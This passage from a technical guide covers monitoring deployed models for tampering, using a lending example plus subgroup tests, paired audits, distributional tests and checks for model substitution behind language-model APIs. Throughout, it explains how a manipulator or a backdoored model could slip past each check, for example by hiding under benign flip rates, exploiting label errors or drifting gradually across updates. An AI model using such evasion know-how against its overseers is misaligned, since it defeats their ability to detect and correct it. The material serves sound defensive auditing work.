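Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 42% of the patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this figure from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, SHIFT no longer found a significant fall due to the mix of cases.

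The diagnosis was useful, but overall accuracy had also dropped visibly, so the case does not show how SHIFT performs when an attacker keeps the overall figures steady. SHIFT also assumes that the model stays the same. If an insider had altered the lender's model, SHIFT could still find where errors had risen, but it would probably attribute the rise to a change in the applicants' behaviour. The lender should check the change log before accepting this explanation.

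### Missing labels and late outcomes

Subgroup tests require data on who belongs to which group, which many lenders don't record. Lenders can infer it from other information, such as names and addresses, but mistakes shrink the measured gap. Suppose a rule correctly labels 80% of group B but also labels 10% of group A as B. The approval rates for the inferred groups would be 53.7% and 38.3%, so the gap would appear to be 15 points instead of 25. The z-score would still be 13, but the test could miss a subtler manipulation because it would need about 2.7 times as many cases to detect the same harm.

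That calculation assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. A manipulator who knows the labelling rule can exploit its mistakes. Every month, the rule labels 400 members of B as A. If the lender normally approves half of them, the manipulator can reject them all and approve 200 more of the other applicants labelled A. Neither inferred group's approval rate changes, but B's true rate falls from 50% to 40%. Asking a random sample of applicants for their group would expose this, because the lender could compare the decisions with the true labels.

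Some applicants decline to say which subgroup they belong to, and they need a separate category. If the lender leaves them out, the tests will not detect a change in their approval rate.

Late outcomes also delay subgroup accuracy tests. If defaults take a year to appear, group B loses 4,800 approvals before the lender can test accuracy on the first month. Even then, precision is the only performance figure that doesn't rely on estimates for rejected applicants, and it rose for B during the manipulation.

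Early or imprecise signs of the outcome, called weak labels, can help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimates multicalibration error from them. In its simulations, the estimation error shrank with the square root of the sample size, as it would with true labels. But the simulations assume that the auditor knows how the weak labels relate to the true ones. A lender could learn from past loans how often a missed first payment leads to default, but only for people it approved.

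For small groups, the lender can combine several months of data. A group with 100 applications a month takes about eight months to reach the 780 cases needed to detect a 5-point fall, and the lender needs to correct for any repeated tests during that time. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for such groups, and reports that fairness metrics built on them encourage organisations to collect more data. A lender that sees an interval from 20% to 50% at least knows that it can't tell whether the group has been harmed.

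### Should the list of groups be secret?

A manipulator who knows which groups the lender tests can keep each group's rate steady while shifting harm to people in certain combinations of those groups, as in the four-cell table. The obvious response is to keep the list of tested groups secret or choose the groups at random.

Suppose the lender picks two of the four cells at random each month and tests their combined approval rate. Of the six possible pairs, one has a rate of 70%, one has a rate of 30%, and the other four are each at 50%. The lender has a one-in-three chance of finding the manipulation in any month, and the chance that it goes undetected for ten months is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The manipulator cannot improve these odds by studying last month's test.

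With only four cells, the lender could test each one every month. Testing extra groups reduces statistical power so little that, wherever the lender can enumerate the groups, testing them all is better than testing a secret list. Random choice is more useful for choices with no natural answer, such as where one age band ends and the next begins, or which five of 40 features to cross this month. Purely random collections of profiles work badly when there are many profiles, because most collections contain about as many winners as losers. It is better to randomise among groups that a person could describe, such as combinations of two or three features.

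Keeping the groups secret makes results harder to reproduce. An outside auditor who doesn't know the groups can't repeat the test, and results can't be compared from month to month if the groups change. A dishonest lender could also keep drawing new groups until the results looked fair. An insider who can read the monitoring code can still see which groups are tested.

The lender can avoid most of these problems by choosing the groups after it has locked the month's decisions in a log that nobody can edit. It could take the random numbers from a public source, such as a lottery draw on a date fixed in advance, and publish the rule that turns them into groups. Nobody could have known the groups while making the decisions, and anyone with access to the log could repeat the test. The lender would compare a new group with its past by applying the same definition to earlier months, so it has to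 keep every feature of every application, not just the monthly totals.

Whether or not the groups are chosen at random, subgroup tests cannot detect harm that depends on an unrecorded feature or harm to a group smaller than the lender's minimum size for testing.

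## What do paired audits show that separate averages do not?

Subgroup tests compare averages over different people, such as this month's applicants and last month's. A paired audit compares two decisions on the same application, so differences between applicants can't affect the result. A reference comparison runs each application through both the deployed model and a reference model (a trusted copy or an earlier version) to show whose decisions have changed. A correspondence audit runs two versions of an application, differing only in a group marker such as a name, through one model to show whether the marker affects the decision.

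### The same application through two models

Suppose the lender kept a copy of its model from before the manipulation and runs this month's 10,000 applications through it. The old model approves 400 members of group B whom the deployed model rejected, and rejects 400 members of group A whom the deployed model approved. If no other decision differs, the flip rate (the share of cases on which the two models give different decisions) is 800 ÷ 10,000, or 8%, even though both models approve 50% of applicants overall.

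McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether flips go mostly one way. If b applicants lose approval and c gain it,

statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

When flips are equally likely to go either way, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

| | Lose approval | Gain approval | Flip rate | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 400 | 5% | 400 |
| Group B | 400 | 0 | 20% | 400 |
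| All | 400 | 400 | 8% | 0 |

The test shows no effect when run on all applications together, because losses and gains cancel, as they do in the approval rate. The lender has to look at the flip rate, the direction of flips within each group, or both. The flip rate doesn't require group labels, so if someone had targeted a group the lender doesn't record, the lender would still see 800 changed decisions and could look for what the 400 applicants who lost approval have in common.

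Pairing also removes the effect of a changing mix of applicants. In the earlier example, an influx of higher-income applicants hid a cut for lower-income ones. A reference comparison would show 400 losses and no gains.

A paired audit usually needs fewer cases as well. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of language models and found that the standard formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many cases as McNemar's test. The difference is larger when the attack causes the only changes in outcomes. Six flips in the same direction are then enough for significance at the 5% level, because if flips were equally likely in either direction, all six would match only 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). The lender could detect a 5-point cut in a group's approval rate four times out of five with about 160 applications, compared with 780 for the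 unpaired test.

Once the lender knows the outcomes, it can run the same test on right and wrong decisions. In group B, 300 decisions went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, so the statistic is 100. For all applicants it is again zero. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies an exact version of this test to language models and adds a "max drop" test for declines confined to one task. The max drop test takes the task with the most significant decline and simulates how large the worst decline would be by chance. For one 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, the test on pooled tasks found no significant decline (p = 0.21), but the max drop test did (p = 0.014). The paper makes 17 such comparisons, so a single p-value this low could be luck. A lender could use the same method with groups in place of tasks.

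### Why do honest updates change decisions?

A flip rate of 8% does not prove tampering, because harmless changes also flip decisions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports such flips in language models compressed to save memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

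The changes cancel because a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong, so compression changes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. In the largest Llama 2 model, one 4-bit method changed 13.2% of wrong answers and 5.0% of right ones. There are more right answers to begin with, and a changed wrong answer has a fair chance of becoming right, so about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Compression produces this cancellation without anyone intending it, whereas a manipulator has to engineer it.

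In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) found an extreme case among models that choose from a fixed list of answers. A 4-bit version of one model got only six fewer questions right out of 31,275, but 436 of its answers had become wrong, 430 had become right, and 134 had changed from one wrong answer to another.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how many decisions changed without any compression. Computers round intermediate results, and the order of additions varies with the software, the hardware and the number of requests processed together, so a borderline decision can change when any of these does. They ran 69,370 mortgage applications through a small language model. A faster but less precise arithmetic setting changed 21 decisions on one graphics processor and 23 on another. Compressing the model to 8-bit form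 changed 1,789.

Retraining has a larger effect. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained chemistry classifiers on random resamples of the same data. Accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 points between two retrainings, depending on the data set, but a far larger share of individual predictions changed. Models that pick their answers partly at random also give different answers to the same input. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests in which clinical language models received the same prompt twice.

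| What changed | Decisions that flipped | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Server restarted | 0–0.92% | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| Software, batch size or low-level code | 0.25–0.67% | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| Compression to 8 bits | 0.9–2.1% | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| Compression to 4 bits | 3.5–5.8% | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| Retraining on resampled data | 8.0–21.8% | Prastalo and Jablonka |
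| Nothing, but the model samples at random | 2.5–23.7% | Tests cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* |

Whether the lender's 8% is unusually high therefore depends on its change log. After a restart, 8% would be more than eight times the highest rate in the table, but after a retraining it would be at the bottom of the range.

Accuracy figures alone put loose limits on the flip rate. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, point out that models with 90% and 91% accuracy can disagree on 1% to 19% of cases. Two versions of the lender's model, each 80% accurate, could disagree on up to 40%. Real models may disagree far less than these maximums, as Singh and Castillo (2026) found for similarly accurate models in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*.

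A buyer of a hosted model may not have a copy of the model or its change log, but can save its answers to a fixed set of cases and compare them with its answers to the same cases later. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) did this with commercial services for recognising speech, facial emotion and the sentiment of text. Between 2020 and 2021, accuracy changed by more than 1 point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and data set. The paper recommends comparing confusion matrices, since these can change even if accuracy does not. In the lender example, the overall confusion matrix doesn't change either, so the buyer would need to compare matrices for each group or compare individual answers. The paper's sampling method, which concentrates queries on the kinds of cases where answers vary most, needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling.

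### How much can benign flips hide?

The lender can estimate its own benign flip rate by making honest updates and comparing them. For retraining, Prastalo and Jablonka draw ten random samples with replacement, each as large as the original training data, then train a model on each and compare all 45 pairs on the same test cases. One repeat isn't enough for restarts. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the same 4-bit model three times, two of the pairs differed on 22 of 2,400 decisions and the third on only 4. They also advise running both models in the same software, because the effects of different software and of compression aren't additive.

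Each group needs its own estimate of the normal flip rate, because a higher rate in group B than in group A could be benign. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that flips cluster near the decision threshold and become rarer with more training data. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which disagreement between equally good models fell disproportionately on minority groups.

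Suppose honest retrainings flip between 6% and 10% of the lender's decisions, and the lender raises an alarm above 10%. If a manipulator's update would have flipped 6% anyway, the manipulator can add 400 flips without setting off the alarm. That is enough to move 200 approvals from B to A, which would cut B's approval rate by 10 percentage points.

Checking the direction of flips leaves much less room for an attack to go undetected. If benign flips in B are equally likely to be gains or losses, the difference between the number of gains and the number of losses has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of flips. The table gives the net loss at which McNemar's test has about an even chance of raising an alarm, if the total number of flips stays at its benign level.

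| Benign flip rate in B | Flips in B a month | Net loss of approvals | Fall in B's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 9 | 0.4 points |
| 8% | 160 | 25 | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 400 | 39 | 2.0 points |

However, flips are not always balanced even when nobody has tampered with the model. The 8-bit version of a larger model that Zhang and Chu tested classified 54% of people as employed, compared with 45% for the original. In the hospital study by Siddappa and colleagues, the model updated with laboratory data flagged 1.3% of visits without such data, while the model retrained in the ordinary way flagged 7.2%. One-way flips alone therefore do not prove manipulation.

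The lender can record how far B's approvals move between honest retrainings instead of assuming balance. If they move by up to 60, the alarm limit should be about 60 instead of 25. This also partly answers Kübler and colleagues' objection that there is no principled figure for how many flips to expect. In their tests, two compressed models flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of scores, but only the second was significantly less accurate. They prefer to test for a fall in accuracy, but a manipulator who holds accuracy steady on pooled data would pass that test. A limit based on honest retrainings is less rigorous but can be set for each group.

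The lender can also check how close the flipped applicants were to the cut-off. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model, 86% of the flips from one kind of 4-bit compression were on the 16% of questions where the original model's confidence was below 70%. Only 11 of 18,125 answers flipped where its confidence was at least 90%. The lender's manipulation removes 40% of B's approvals, and that many applicants are unlikely to have all been borderline. Someone who needed only 25 rejections could choose borderline applicants, and this check would not reveal the manipulation.

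Comparing scores as well as decisions can reveal a changed rule. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of language models. The share of top-ranked words that changed was close to the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities, averaged over the text), with a median ratio of 1.05. Loan decisions with a cut-off may not follow the same ratio, but an insider who raised the cut-off for B would flip decisions without changing any score, so the distance would be zero.

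Finally, the lender can reduce the noise by averaging several models trained on different resamples. In Prastalo and Jablonka's study, this cut flip rates by 40% to 54% with no loss of accuracy. Cutting the lender's benign flips from 8% to 4% would lower the net loss that can stay hidden in B from 25 approvals to about 18.

### Comparing generated text under a shared seed

Two honest runs of a language model can soon diverge, because the model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this randomness by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed. For each possible token i, the model computes a raw score ℓᵢ, and the seed fixes a random number gᵢ. The model then outputs the token with the highest value of

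ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness.

The checker runs the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and recomputes these values. At each position, the DiFR score is the highest value minus the value of the token that the provider actually output. The score is zero when the provider's token has the highest value, as it did for over 98% of tokens. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares that average with averages from honest runs on various kinds of hardware.

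This method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, honest runs varied so much between processors that the basic score could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One software package produced discrepancies in honest runs about as large as those from the 8-bit memory, so the researchers left it out of their main baseline. An operator must also decide which variation to count as honest, and a broader definition lets a manipulator hide larger changes.

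If a model treats only group B's files differently, scores from everyone else's files dilute the effect on the average DiFR score, so the checker should calculate a separate average for each group. A statistic that gives more weight to rare, large deviations may also help. Karvonen and colleagues needed one to detect a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens in their noisiest model.

### The same applicant with a different name

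Correspondence audits come from research on discrimination by employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces them to a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with fictitious applications. The applications were matched except for distinctively White- or Black-sounding names, so a difference in callback rates was evidence that employers responded to the name. An auditor can test a model in the same way, sending it both versions of an application without one affecting the answer to the other.

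*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each language model on 24,024 pairs of Black and White versions of résumés and 48,048 pairs of male and female versions. The racial callback gap is the percentage of White versions that get a yes minus the percentage of Black versions that do. If the Black and White versions got different answers in 5% of pairs, an audit of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 percentage points.

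Audits of the same product can reach different results. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reviews tests of Jev, a commercial decision model that companies use to score job candidates. One audit changed pronouns in descriptions of people at work and reported that 1% to 18% of verdicts shifted with gender, across Jev and an open model. Another found no demographic effect in Jev across 150 scenarios. The paper attributes the disagreement partly to differences in how the audits asked their questions.

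Randomness in a system's output can also look like discrimination. In the clinical tests cited by *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, one system changed its action in 8.7% of repeats of an unchanged prompt, so if 8% of actions changed when the name was changed, that would not by itself be evidence of bias. The pain management audit therefore uses the same seed for both versions of a case and reports the benign rate alongside its results. It also uses two names per group to separate the effect of the group from the effect of a particular name.

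A correspondence audit needs no reference model, outcome data or past decisions. If the manipulated lending model uses a group field as input, the lender can resubmit group B's 2,000 applications with that field changed to A. If this restores the 400 lost approvals and changes no other decisions, McNemar's statistic is again 400.

### Where matched pairs fail

**The model may use a proxy.** Zhang and Chu's mortgage models did not take race, ethnicity or sex as inputs, so changing those fields could not change a decision, however unequal the approval rates were. An insider could also cut B's approvals by rejecting applications from certain postcodes. Both versions of each application have the same postcode and get the same decision, so the audit shows no flips while B's approval rate falls to 30%. A reference comparison would still show the 400 lost approvals.

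**The pairs may be unrealistic.** Changing only the name can produce a combination of details that hardly ever occurs, and the model's output is then weak evidence about real applicants. Changing the postcode, school and employer as well could make the file more realistic, but the two files would then differ in ways that might legitimately affect the decision. A model might also recognise unrealistic files as tests, which is a problem for limited audits in general.

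The way a question is presented can affect a model's answer more than the marker does. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that reversing the order of two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. They recommend running every such question in both orders.

**Standard test pairs may lack a backdoor's trigger.** The backdoored lending model described earlier approves 50% of both groups when the trigger is absent, so these pairs would show no difference. Pairs made from live applications could expose the backdoor. If 1% of B's applications contain the trigger, the lender has 20 triggered files a month. The model approves three of them as submitted, and ten after the lender changes the group field to A. Seven decisions would all change in the same direction by chance only 1.6% of the time. Monitoring B's approval rate would usually miss a trigger this rare.

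A paired audit works only if the model would give both versions of a file the same decision without the attack. If the model samples at random, benign flips would hide seven one-way flips. The audit also fails if the trigger works on any file and the attacker puts it only in B's files.

### What if the reference model is compromised?

If the reference model contains the same backdoor or was trained on the same poisoned data, it makes the same harmful decisions as the deployed model, and the flip rate is zero. A low flip rate is evidence only that little has changed since the lender saved the reference. Retraining on resamples of the poisoned data doesn't help, because most of the retrained models will probably learn the same errors.

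Zhang and Chu checked a cryptographic fingerprint of their models' weights before each run, which would reveal any alteration made after the fingerprint was taken. A lender can do the same for its reference model and have someone outside the team keep the fingerprint. The check can't show that the model was clean in the first place.

A reference model that another team trains on separately collected data would give better protection, because it would not share the supplier's backdoor or the poisoned records. But two separately built models disagree more often. At a 20% benign flip rate, the deployed model could take 39 approvals a month from B with an even chance of going undetected. The true figure is probably higher, because benign differences between the models may favour one group. The 400 lost approvals would still stand out.

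Replacing the reference at every update creates another weakness, because a manipulated version then becomes the standard for the next one. If each of 12 updates cut B's monthly approvals by 25, each comparison would show at most a borderline change, but B would end up with 300 fewer approvals a month, a fall of 15 points. The lender should also compare each new version with the oldest one it trusts. Legitimate differences from that version will grow as the model is retrained on newer data, so the lender also needs a set of applications with independently verified outcomes to judge which version is right.

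## Which distributional checks see the change?

A paired audit needs a reference model or matched versions of an application. A lender without either can still compare two sets of past decisions, such as those from two different months. A distributional check, which statisticians call a two-sample test, compares whole sets of observations, not just their averages, to find out whether both could have come from the same distribution. The choice of variables usually matters more than the choice of test.

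### What moves in the lender example?

Sorting the lender's applications by group and decision gives four categories:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 40% | 44% | +4 points |
| A, rejected | 40% | 36% | −4 points |
| B, approved | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| B, rejected | 10% | 14% | +4 points |

The total variation distance is therefore

½ × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.08

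Group A still makes up 80% of applications, and the lender still approves 50% of them overall, so the distance is zero for group alone and for decision alone. The next table gives the distance for other sets of variables and also covers the second manipulation, which swaps good and bad risks within each group.

| Variables compared | 400 approvals moved from B to A | Good and bad risks swapped within each group |
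|---|---|---|
| Group, decision or outcome alone | 0 | 0 |
| Decision and outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Group and outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Group and decision | 0.08 | 0 |
| Group and whether the decision was correct | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Group, decision and outcome | 0.08 | 0.12 |

A check that doesn't include group membership misses both manipulations. A check on group membership and decision together can detect the first manipulation without waiting for repayments, but it can never detect the second.

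For a fixed set of applicants, this distance can't exceed the flip rate, because each flip moves one application between categories. Here both are 0.08, because all the flips within each group go in the same direction. Errors in group labels shrink the distance. With the earlier imperfect labelling rule, the distance for group and decision falls from 0.08 to 0.056.

### How do the main tests work?

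The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** compares one numerical variable at a time. For each value x, it takes the share of observations at or below x in the old sample, F₀(x), and in the new one, F₁(x), and finds the largest gap:

D = maximum over x of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

At the 5% level, the alarm threshold is 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) ÷ (n₀n₁)), where n₀ and n₁ are the sample sizes. For two months of 10,000 applications each, the threshold is 0.019. If the lender tests 40 features separately, the Bonferroni correction raises it to about 0.027.

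Testing each feature separately is simple, but it cannot detect a change in the correlation between features. In the lender example, D would be zero for both group and decision, apart from chance variation. The lender can detect the change by combining group and decision into one variable with four categories and using a chi-squared test, which sums (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over every category in both samples. For the months before and after the manipulation, the result is 207, far above the 5% threshold of 7.8.

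**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares all the variables at once. It uses a kernel, which is a function k that measures how similar two records are. If x and x′ are old records, and y and y′ are new ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

When both samples come from the same distribution, records are about as similar across samples as within them, so the result is close to zero.

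The kernel k determines which changes MMD can detect. Suppose k is 1 if two applications match on both group and decision, and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared changes in the four categories, 4 × 0.04² = 0.0064. If k instead adds 1 for a matching group and 1 for a matching decision, MMD² is zero, because this kernel compares only the overall shares of each group and each decision, which haven't changed. With a universal kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, but detecting a difference may take a very large sample.

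The **Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single variable, it equals the area between the curves F₀ and F₁, so checking features separately misses the same changes as before. For group and decision together, it depends on how the analyst scales them. If changing a record's decision counts as a move of 1 and changing its group counts as a move of c, the distance is 0.08 times the smaller of 1 and c. Coding the groups as 0.1 apart would cut the distance to 0.008.

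MMD and the Wasserstein distance measure a difference, but they don't by themselves show how large a difference chance would produce. Dolin and colleagues describe a permutation test that works with any such measure:

1. Compute the distance between the old and new samples.
2. Pool the records, shuffle them and split them into two samples of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between these samples, and repeat the shuffle about 1,000 times.
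4. Count how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

This controls the false-alarm rate without assuming a particular shape for the data, although it does assume that the records are independent.

A **classifier two-sample test** trains a model on half of each sample to tell old records from new ones, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the model should be right about 50% of the time, so accuracy reliably above that is evidence of a change.

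In the lender example, the best rule for telling new records from old is to label approved applicants from A and rejected applicants from B as new. This rule correctly labels 58% of new records and 50% of old ones, or 54% overall. In general, with equal numbers of old and new records, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × the total variation distance. A decision tree could learn the rule, but a logistic regression that used group and decision as separate inputs could not, because neither input alone distinguishes the two months.

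A classifier can also help locate the change. It would give rejected applicants from B the highest score, a 58% probability of being new, so a person reviewing the top-ranked cases would see mostly members of the harmed group.

### Many features and small groups

If the classifier has found the best rule, a power of 80% requires about

7.8 ÷ (total variation distance)²

held-out records, half of them old and half new. For the lender's manipulation, this is about 1,200. But suppose a group with 100 applicants a month loses all 50 of its approvals to other people. The distance is only 0.01, so the test needs about 78,000 held-out records. If the lender already suspected this group, ten applications would be enough, because ten rejections in a row would happen by chance only one time in a thousand.

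*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, a 2023 paper, describes a version that uses the classifier's raw scores instead of counting its correct guesses. This gives more weight to cases where the classifier is confident, which should help when a small group's treatment has changed completely.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several methods for detecting shifts in image data, using images altered in various ways. Shifts were harder to detect when they affected a smaller share of the images. The best method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the output probabilities of an existing image classifier. With 1,000 new images, it detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten. With 100 images, the figures were 64% and 25%. Classifiers trained to tell old images from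 new ones did badly with 100 images or fewer, but caught up with larger samples.

Extra features also make detection harder. A common kernel for MMD falls off with the squared distance between records, relative to the typical distance in the data, so two applications that differ only in group and decision look more alike as features are added. If the features are independent and on similar scales, having ten times as many reduces the signal from a changed relationship between two of them by a factor of about 100, but reduces chance variation by a factor of only about three. The Wasserstein distance has a similar problem. With ten continuous features, halving its estimation error can take about 1,000 times as much data.

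Reducing the data to a few summary variables helps, but a manipulator can exploit this too. Rabanser and colleagues note that one can easily construct a shift that changes the inputs but not the summary, and they say their approach is not a defence against worst-case attacks. In the lender example, a test that used the model's scores as the summary would miss a raised cut-off for B.

Tests on real medical images also gave very uneven results. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) simulated changes in patient mix and image quality using 130,486 retinal images. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, a classifier test always detected the shifts in image quality and in the share of patients with other diseases. It detected a shift in patients' sex only 4% of the time, no better than the false-alarm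 rate. With 30,000 training images, the detection rate for that shift rose to 79%. A kernel test on smaller versions of the images detected the quality shift 42% of the time.

These tests compared only the images. The lender's equivalent would be to compare only the applications. If the manipulator changes decisions but the same kinds of people still apply, a test on applications cannot detect the change, however large the sample.

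In a large sample, a test can also detect a harmless difference. Rabanser and colleagues found one between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. For the lender, a test on group and decision would also flag a change in the share of applicants from each group, even if each group's approval rate stayed the same. Comparing each group's approval rate over time would then show whether the treatment of applicants had changed too.

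### Average performance and local failures

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals routinely use formal tests like these on AI systems that predict diagnoses or risks. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Under their proposal, a hospital would first test for changes in the data. If it found one, it would test whether the model's performance had suffered, and then look for the patients affected.

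For performance, the proposal contrasts two kinds of test. The first compares an average, such as accuracy, before and after deployment. If M₀ is the old accuracy, M₁ the new one and τ the largest acceptable fall, it raises an alarm when the data show that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

The second marks each prediction as right or wrong and tests whether the joint distribution of patients' features and this mark has changed. It can therefore detect when a model has become worse for some patients and better for others.

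Applied to the lender, the first test detects nothing, because accuracy is 80% in both periods. The second can detect the manipulation if group is among the features, since the distance for group and correctness is 0.04. But it requires outcomes. Testing group and decision together does not, so it would detect the same manipulation sooner, and the distance is twice as large, at 0.08. The test of correctness is more useful for the second manipulation.

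A lender that tested performance only after finding a change in the applicants could also miss the manipulation, because it might never run the test that could expose it. A lender worried about tampering should test performance on a fixed schedule.

The proposal is a position paper with no experiments of its own. It leaves open how to find the affected subgroup and how to deal with scarce labels, though it points to methods that choose which cases to label so that a test needs fewer labels.

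### Which language model is answering?

Many companies use language models through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider's computers and receive responses. The provider could switch to a cheaper or altered model without telling them. Several tests can detect such a switch from the text of the responses alone.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD to samples of text from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models that hide a watermark in their text. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for under $1 per audit.

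This kernel adds up matches at each position separately, so it has the same weakness as the kernel that compared group and decision separately. It can't detect a change in which tokens occur together if the distribution of tokens at each position stays the same. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell every pair of distributions apart, but it needed far fewer samples than universal kernels to detect the changes they tested.

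Repeating prompts may reveal to a dishonest provider that it is being tested. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once, using 100 prompts from real conversations. The test works as follows:

1. Get one response to each prompt from the API and 100 from the trusted copy.
2. Score each response by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely tokens its words tend to be. (The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank.)
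3. Find the share r of the 100 trusted responses that score lower than the API's response, breaking ties at random.
4. If the models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Sort the n values of r and measure their departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1 ÷ (12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1) ÷ (2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that the provider sent to a substitute, from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three models, the average was 0.39 to 0.64, somewhat better than the MMD test. Against 8-bit versions, it was only 0.05 to 0.13. Hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

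Harmless differences can cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on a different processor, their test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%. One real service left out the space at the start of each response, and the MMD test flagged it every time. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

Honest providers also use different temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repetition. In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, presented a method that allows for these differences. It measures how surprising each response is to the claimed model. For a token t, let sₜ be its surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ the surprise that the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² the variance. The response's score is

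z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σₜ σₜ²)

The method finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to about zero, which accounts for most differences in settings. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would normally produce. To set this limit, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 configurations and uses the highest of their 95th percentiles.

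On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table gives the method's power against a closely related substitute for each of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it.

| Claimed model and length of responses | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10% substituted, 100 requests | 10% substituted, 200 requests | 10% substituted, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 9% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
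| Qwen, long | 19% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, short | 29% | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

When Mei and colleagues adapted the two older tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, neither had any power against 10% substitution on short responses with 200 requests. API-TAIL also had low power, at most 7%, when one provider's copy of the previous Qwen release replaced the current model on long responses, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the responses substituted.

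The MMD test and the rank test need a trusted copy of the model, and API-TAIL needs its weights. For a closed model, a customer can instead compare the API's current responses with earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) does this with prompts where two or more next tokens are tied for most likely, because even a small change in the model can alter the response. The paper reports a thirtyfold reduction in cost over existing methods.

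### What happened with resold models?

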